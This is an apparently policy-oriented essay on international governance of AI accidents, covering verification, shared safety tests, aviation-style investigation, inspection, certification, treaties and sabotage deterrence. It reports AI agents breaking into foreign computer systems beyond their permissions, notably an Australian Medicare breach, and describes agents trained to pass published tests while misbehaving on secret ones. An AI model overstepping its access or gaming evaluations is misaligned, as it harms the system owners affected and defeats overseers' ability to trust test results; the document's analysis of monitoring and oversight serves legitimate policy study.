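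For these reasons, Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of effort. Civilian agents are easier to check when they run in a few large data centres, where monitors can record which version is in use. But even there, proving something about every use of a model requires knowing about every copy, which is nearly impossible once a developer has published the weights.

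### The locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States helped the Soviet Union, its main enemy, keep nuclear weapons under control. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Early versions were electromechanical switches with a four-digit code. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to fit these locks to all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962).

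The United States shared the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. It kept the detailed circuitry and the design of its warheads secret because these could have helped an enemy bypass a lock or build a better bomb. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away sensitive information. It is uncertain how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice, because Moscow already kept its warheads under tight central control.

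RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives more credit to earlier contact between American and Soviet experts, and blames the lack of such contact for the later failure to share locks with China and Pakistan. Ding's explanation fits the Soviet case better, because passing on a simple idea takes little contact. Contact probably matters more when the technology is complicated.

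American officials refused Pakistan partly because they also feared that better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could raise the overall risk. RAND compares this to giving a reckless driver seatbelts and better brakes. A government with more reliable AI might likewise use it in weapons or power grids where it would not have risked the old version.

AI safety techniques are also harder to separate from performance than a lock is from a bomb. RAND gives three examples:

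- Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. This can make a model less harmful, but also more useful, or more obedient to whatever values the developer chooses.
- A test of how well a model can hack can also serve as training material for a better hacker.
- Research into how models work internally helps developers check them, but has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

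Some AI safety measures can be shared without giving away an advantage. For example, a rule that an agent must wait for a person's approval before changing anything on an outside server is easy to explain and adds nothing to the agent's abilities. The United States could tell China how the rule works while keeping the code that enforces it secret.

How much of its lead a country loses by sharing a technique also depends on how soon the rival would have discovered it anyway. If a technique would save Chinese developers two months, but they would have found it in three weeks, sharing it shortens the United States' lead by at most three weeks. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually find most of these techniques, but warns that even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster.

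### Which safety research can rivals share?

American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of joint work by asking whether cooperation could:

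- advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They concluded that protocols and verification research are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rank the areas within each pair.

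| Area | Why sharing can be safe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an incident | They record what both sides already know | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Research on verification | It mostly confirms claims about a system without improving it | A hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
| Infrastructure, such as testing software or shared computers | General testing software reveals little | A rival could use shared computers for other purposes |
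| Evaluations of models | Tests for false or biased answers reveal few secrets | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities could help a rival |

The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and it covers only the risks, so the safest area may not be the most useful. For example, two governments could agree on a definition of "incident" without preventing any incidents, while jointly testing hacking agents might prevent several but reveal much more to each other. Bucknall and colleagues point to safer topics within each of the riskier areas and do not suggest avoiding those areas.

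RAND also favours less technical topics, such as risk management and incident reporting. It adds that the United States could learn from China, whose three main AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting.

### A shared test for agents that exceed their permissions

Suppose the United States and China want to know whether an agent will break into a computer when it cannot get information legitimately, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. They create 1,000 simulated tasks in which the agent has to find a figure on a website that denies it access, and they record whether it stops, asks for help or breaks in.

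The two countries could share the protocol at little risk. It would define a break-in, set the number of attempts and list the safeguards that should be switched on. They could also run the tests with public software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*.

The tasks are more sensitive. If breaking in requires an unknown software flaw, sharing the test gives the rival a new way to attack. The designers could avoid this by leaving a password in plain view and telling the agent not to use it. The test would then measure whether the agent respects limits rather than how well it can hack. Training an agent to pass would teach it nothing about breaking in, though it might learn to behave well only in that kind of test.

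Secret tasks would help to detect this. Suppose the two countries publish 800 of the tasks and each keeps 100 secret. A Chinese agent breaks in during 10 of the 200 secret tasks but none of the published ones. Its overall rate is 1%, but its 5% rate on the secret tasks suggests that its developer trained it to pass the published ones. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, predicts a similar division, in which scientists standardise some tests for open use and governments classify others.

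The countries would then have to decide how to check the scores:

1. Each could test its own agents and report the results. This would reveal almost nothing, but a government could lie.
2. Each could let the other's experts watch the tests. Lying would be harder, but the experts might learn how the agent works.
3. Both could send their encrypted agents and secret tasks to a neutral data centre. This would protect the most secrets, but the centre does not exist yet.

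Even the third arrangement would prove something only about the agent the developer sent to the centre. The developer could submit a cautious version and release a bolder one. To rule this out, monitors would have to compare the tested agent's cryptographic commitment with that of the version running in the developer's data centres, and repeat the test after each update. They could not do this for copies on private machines.

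A successful test could still lead to more accidents if it encouraged companies to use agents much more widely. But the countries could begin with the protocol and the published tasks, which need no new technology. They would learn something even if they never trusted each other's scores.

### Secret projects

Critics of verification object that a state could obey the rules at its declared sites and break them at a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that nobody can rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

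How much this matters depends on where the limit on computing is set. 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could perform 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in about a month. Even 100,000 would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁷, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it permits more dangerous models. Enforcement also gets harder as researchers find ways to get the same results with less computing.

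A state doesn't have to catch every violation if it can detect a serious one in time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so after two years of pausing, the trailing country would need less than six months.

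The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once that time falls below about seven months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also did a verified amount of extra safety research, the original 18.9 months would increase to 25.5. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and a hypothetical scenario, but they show why a monitoring method that works today might not support a long agreement.

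Secret projects threaten an agreement on testing less than they threaten a pause. A state has less to gain from hiding an untested agent, and an agent that works on the public internet may leave traces that others can find. But such an agreement would still fail to prevent some accidents at hidden sites. OpenAI's agents broke into foreign systems before release, and a secret project's agents could do the same.

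### Espionage under cover of cooperation

Inspectors could be spies, and monitoring equipment could transmit more than it should. Harack and colleagues suggest using older manufacturing methods to build simple monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips, so that rival countries could make or examine them together. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. States could also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors visiting a data centre would learn nothing about a base.

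These measures would reduce the danger without removing it. A neutral data centre that held both countries' best models would be a prime target for hackers, and Harack and colleagues say more research is needed on resisting extremely sophisticated attacks. Governments will probably accept checks on ordinary commercial agents long before they let a rival's equipment near their military systems.

### False confidence

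A test can also persuade people that an unsafe system is safe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state might prove beyond doubt that a model scored below a certain level on a risk test, and that the test might still miss the danger. They leave the choice of rules to separate research, so their methods could confirm compliance with a rule even if that rule is useless.

Governments could limit this problem by treating a pass as valid only for the version of an agent and the conditions tested, and by comparing test results with later accidents. If agents broke into systems in one test in 1,000 but in one real task in 100, the test would need to change. However, developers seldom publish the figures needed for this comparison.

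## Which institutions could close the gaps?

No international body investigates AI accidents, and no rule requires developers to warn every country harmed by their systems. Most proposals copy an institution from aviation or nuclear power, and none would perform all six functions needed to contain an accident. The aviation model best suits notification and investigation, the two most neglected functions. A group of countries could adopt it without the United States or China, but their investigators would need records held by American and Chinese developers.

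### Investigation without blame

When an airliner crashes, Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention puts the country where it crashed in charge of the investigation. That country must act as fast as it can, even if its information is incomplete, to notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and each may send a representative. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within a year. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent another accident, so they don't assign blame or liability.

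Aviation separates accident investigation from blame because witnesses who fear punishment may hide their mistakes. Courts can still hold their own proceedings, and compensation has separate rules. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, an airline must pay proven damages for a passenger's death on an international flight, up to roughly $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong.

Annex 13 lets a country investigate accidents involving technology it could not have built. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Indonesia led the investigation and American experts took part. The investigators found that the plane's software had repeatedly pushed its nose down because of one faulty sensor. But investigators can only recommend changes. American regulators let the model keep flying, and less than five months after the first crash another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia,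 killing 157.

The United States and China have worked together under these rules. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators travelled to China and helped read the plane's recorders. Three years later, China had still not published a final report.

Private companies build most airliners and most AI, but a plane crash is hard to miss, while an AI agent can break into a server without anyone noticing. Annex 13 relies on the country where an accident happened to report it, and with AI that country may be the last to find out. An AI version would have to give developers the first duty to report, and require them to keep logs, just as airliners must carry flight recorders.

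Aviation rivals also share an interest in public trust, because a crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline. AI companies have less to fear when the victim of a break-in is not a customer. Governments also have more to hide in AI than in aviation. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, and an AI version would probably exclude military systems too.

Australia's plans after the Medicare breach combine punishment with an incentive to report. The government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age. Engineers would then have good reason to say little, because their statements could help convict their employer. But companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics.

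### Peer review among developers

Three years after Chernobyl, the organisations that ran the world's nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Staff from other operators visit each plant about every four years, watch how people work and give the operator a confidential report. Members also tell each other about faults and near misses.

An older American institute, which the nuclear industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, has more power over its members. It scores their plants, and the industry's insurer considers the scores when setting premiums. In 1988 the institute's harsh criticism helped force out the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, after control-room staff at one of the company's plants had slept on duty. The federal regulator had shut that plant the year before, so the company was responding to government pressure as well as to its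 peers.

AI developers could start peer review without a treaty, and have taken some steps towards it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four American companies founded in 2023, have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

The nuclear association included both private companies and Soviet state bodies, so a mix of public and private ownership doesn't have to prevent peer review. Competition is a bigger obstacle. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions and had little to gain from each other's secrets, whereas an OpenAI engineer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic could learn a lot that would help OpenAI.

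Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect that one major AI failure could likewise frighten investors and the public everywhere, and they think this gives companies a reason to support strong international rules. The break-ins of 2026 did too little damage to test that idea.

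Confidential reviews could prevent accidents, but they would do little for the victims. If one developer's AI agent entered a government's network, a rival developer might learn from the mistake without anyone telling that government.

### An inspection agency

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to notice if eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb,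 goes missing. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council.

Such inspections would not have prevented Chernobyl, because inspectors check whether all the fuel is accounted for, not whether the reactor's design and crew are safe. The IAEA also works on safety, but its safety standards are generally not binding, and its safety reviewers come only when a government invites them. An AI agency that copied only the inspections would look for secret training runs but would not prevent most accidents.

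The amount of computing power to look for would also change, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a limit set today would, after three years, permit a model that now needs eight times the limit.

An AI agency would also face harder politics than the IAEA. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to it. An AI agency would need to begin with the United States and China, and either could veto a punishment in the Security Council. When the IAEA began work in 1957, the US government owned the country's enriched uranium and plutonium and could decide what to show inspectors. For AI inspections today, the government would have to open private companies' data centres.

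Inspections also stop when a country leaves. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Members would agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI and apply them to their own companies. The organization would check whether each country's rules and regulators were good enough. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

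Each member would have to enforce the bans to keep its own certificate. A government that ignored them would risk losing access to members' markets, which would counter the usual temptation to let others bear the cost of sanctions. National regulators would deal with the companies, so American developers would not have to show their models to foreign inspectors. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

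Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and that trade would draw in the rest. Suppose lax rules save a country's companies $5 billion a year, and they earn a 10% profit on exports that the bans would stop. If members buy $30 billion of those exports, the country loses $3 billion by staying out, which is less than it saves, so it has no reason to join. If another country that buys $25 billion becomes a member, the loss rises to $5.5 billion and joining pays.

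The United States already does something similar in aviation by rating other countries' safety regulators. It downgraded Mexico's in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until Mexico regained the top rating in 2023. This pressure worked because Mexico needed the American market, but it is harder to apply to a great power. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering and one of the models for the proposal, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

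If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban American AI and much of the software written with it. The ban would probably hurt a group of middle powers more than the United States. It would also be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a brake pad, and a ban on goods wouldn't stop people from downloading open-weight models.

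### A treaty limiting the most advanced AI

Some proposals would limit AI development itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would allow the most advanced development only if agreed safety conditions are met. Other proposals would stop development until researchers know how to control the resulting systems.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a moratorium is unworkable because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They add that without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

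The argument about armed forces is weaker when applied to a treaty on systems that nobody can control, because no general wants a weapon that ignores orders. The argument about secrecy is stronger, but it depends on how well rivals can verify each other's compliance. Two states that sufficiently feared losing control of AI might keep to a pause if each trusted the other to do the same.

Such a treaty needs both leading powers and could collapse if either left. In February 2019, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of violating it. The treaty ended six months later, and both countries were free to build the missiles again. A limit on the most advanced AI systems would also not cover less capable ones, even though today's agents already break into foreign networks.

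### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state comes close to building superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Its example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

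1. Spies read a developer's messages and enter its offices.
2. Hackers secretly spoil the training of a model or make its chips fail.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centres or their power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think hiding from such attacks would be impractical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better verification.

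*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could adequately monitor the other's projects and disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better defences against hacking could leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's project and bombing a nuclear-armed country.

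Deterrence also influences only deliberate choices, so it doesn't directly prevent accidents, and it could make them more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable, which gives saboteurs cover. This unpredictability also makes ordinary failures look suspicious. If four large training runs failed each year because of ordinary faults and one because of sabotage, a government that retaliated after every failure would be wrong four times out of five. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a rival's laboratory, the agent's owner would look like a state on the first or second step of the ladder.

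Sabotage can itself harm bystanders. Its supporters cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent, but the worm spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. A saboteur who secretly corrupted an AI model might likewise leave a fault that the developer missed and released to customers around the world.

### Overlapping bodies

The Carnegie Endowment paper predicted that a "regime complex" would govern AI, rather than any one of these designs alone. A regime complex is a collection of overlapping institutions with different members and no single one in charge. It can begin without a treaty, work on several problems at once and let small groups act where the whole world can't agree. If one power leaves a body, the others can carry on.

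By December 2026 the prediction had largely come true, with a UN panel, a network of government testers, a Chinese-led organisation and several American-led groups. The paper also warned that rivals might set up competing bodies and that important work could go undone. The four jobs it listed for the system were building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. It did not list accident investigation or compensation, so governments could create many more bodies without filling those gaps.

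The table compares the designs on four tests.

| Design | Main functions | Needs US and Chinese consent? | Must be able to see | If a power leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Notification, investigation | Not to start, but needs developers' records | Logs, instructions and the model after an accident | Others investigate with less evidence |
| Peer review | Standards, testing | No, if both governments allow it | Competitors' working practices | Its companies may have to leave too |
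| Inspection agency | Testing, enforcement by referral | Yes | Chips, data centres and training runs | Inspections there stop |
| Certification | Standards, testing, enforcement | Not to start | Regulators' work and the AI behind traded goods | Members must restrict trade with it |
| Treaty on advanced AI | Standards, enforcement | Yes | All large-scale computing, including secret sites | The limit probably collapses |
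| Threatened sabotage | Enforcement | No | Rivals' secret projects | Nothing to leave, but it fails if projects become invisible |
| Overlapping bodies | Mostly standards | Varies | Varies | The rest continue |

None of the seven designs includes compensation for victims. Governments would need a separate agreement for that, perhaps one that made developers pay for proven damage up to a set limit even if they were not at fault. The Montreal Convention sets a similar rule for airlines.

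### Who would have told Australia?

The Medicare breach is a useful test because its dates are known. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, 2026, and the company emailed Services Australia on September 10. The table assumes that each design was working and that the United States took part.

| Design | Who would have heard | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Australia and the US government | About August 12 |
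| Peer review | Other developers, in confidence | After August 12 |
| Inspection agency | Nobody, if it checked only chips and training runs | – |
| Certification | The US regulator, and Australia if the standards required it | Soon after August 12 |
| Treaty on advanced AI | Nobody, unless it included incident reports | – |
| Threatened sabotage | Perhaps a rival's spies, who would have kept quiet | – |
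| Overlapping bodies | Australia, when OpenAI chose | September 10, as happened |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That reason would not justify a delay under Annex 13, which separates the first notice from the findings. Under an AI version of Annex 13, Australia would have had a preliminary report by September 11, the day its staff opened OpenAI's first email.

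Faster notice would have saved at most 29 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email. The other 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened that delay. Certification could have required such monitoring. Peer reviewers might have noticed before the break-in that experimental agents had live internet access without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

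### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect rapid progress only after a disaster, want governments to prepare now. Negotiators could draft treaties in advance and leave out the hardest questions until a crisis makes governments willing to settle them. A draft amendment on HFC refrigerants existed for years before countries adopted one in 2016. Governments could also give their AI safety institutes formal emergency roles, form joint response teams with allies and rehearse their response. Developers could agree on how to shut down a faulty model.

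The WannaCry attack of 2017 illustrates the difference preparation makes. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's recently established national cybersecurity centre coordinated the response, and the country reformed its emergency planning afterwards. Little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.

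According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is obvious and affects all the major powers equally, and if the field has respected experts and an existing institution to deal with it. A fault that froze banks in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day would meet these conditions fairly well. An American AI agent that blacked out Shanghai would not, because China would bear the harm and blame the United States. Cooperation may therefore be least likely after the kinds of accidents that carry the highest risk of conflict.

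Crises also encourage secrecy and blame, which can hide the cause. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this for COVID-19, where disputes over the origin of the virus undermined cooperation. Even Chernobyl, their best example, is mixed. In August 1986, Soviet experts gave the IAEA a long and surprisingly open account of the accident, but they blamed the operators and played down flaws in the reactor's design. The IAEA's advisers did not publish a full correction until 1992, six years after the accident, although the rules on notification had come within months.

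Governments can sometimes build institutions before a disaster. Fifty-two governments met in Chicago in 1944 to plan civil aviation before mass air travel existed, although a world war had made them more willing to build institutions. Small accidents can also be enough to prompt national action. Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review less than seven weeks after announcing the Medicare breach.

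Waiting is also risky because the first serious crisis could do irreparable damage. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and would prefer agreement before a crisis. Their advice to prepare is sound even if they are wrong about when agreement will come, since a draft treaty or a trained response team would still be useful.

### What middle powers can do first

Countries such as Australia, Canada, India and the Netherlands can set conditions for companies that want to do business with them, even though they cannot make the United States and China sign a treaty. Australia's planned regulator could penalise developers that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would test the models.

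Much of this is still a plan. According to CNA, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the review's recommendations included mandatory reporting. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" it, and nobody has announced a deadline for reports.

One country's law protects only that country. If ten countries passed similar laws, they could agree on a single reporting form and let developers file it once for the whole group. Developers would have less paperwork, and a country that had not noticed a break-in would learn of it when the others did. The group could invite more countries to join without waiting for either leading power.

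The same countries could also investigate together. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest shared forensic facilities for states that can't afford their own. In aviation, a middle power has led a major investigation against the wishes of a great power. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands. Dutch investigators concluded 15 months later that the missile was a Russian-made Buk, although Russia disputed their findings. They had wreckage to examine, whereas an AI investigator would have the victim's server records and any public traces, which may show what an agent did but seldom why.

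Many of these governments hold back because they fear losing access to the best models. Chatham House adds that other countries have yet to copy the EU's AI rules as they copied some of its earlier ones. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Requiring developers to report accidents is a safer first step than banning American models, because reporting is a small burden and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome the requirement.

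Military AI would probably remain outside any such arrangement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that defence exemptions recur across the laws it examined, and that governments often do not publish their military rules. A middle power could demand reports of incidents at AI companies, such as a chatbot company's rogue agent, long before it could demand that an ally report a faulty drone.
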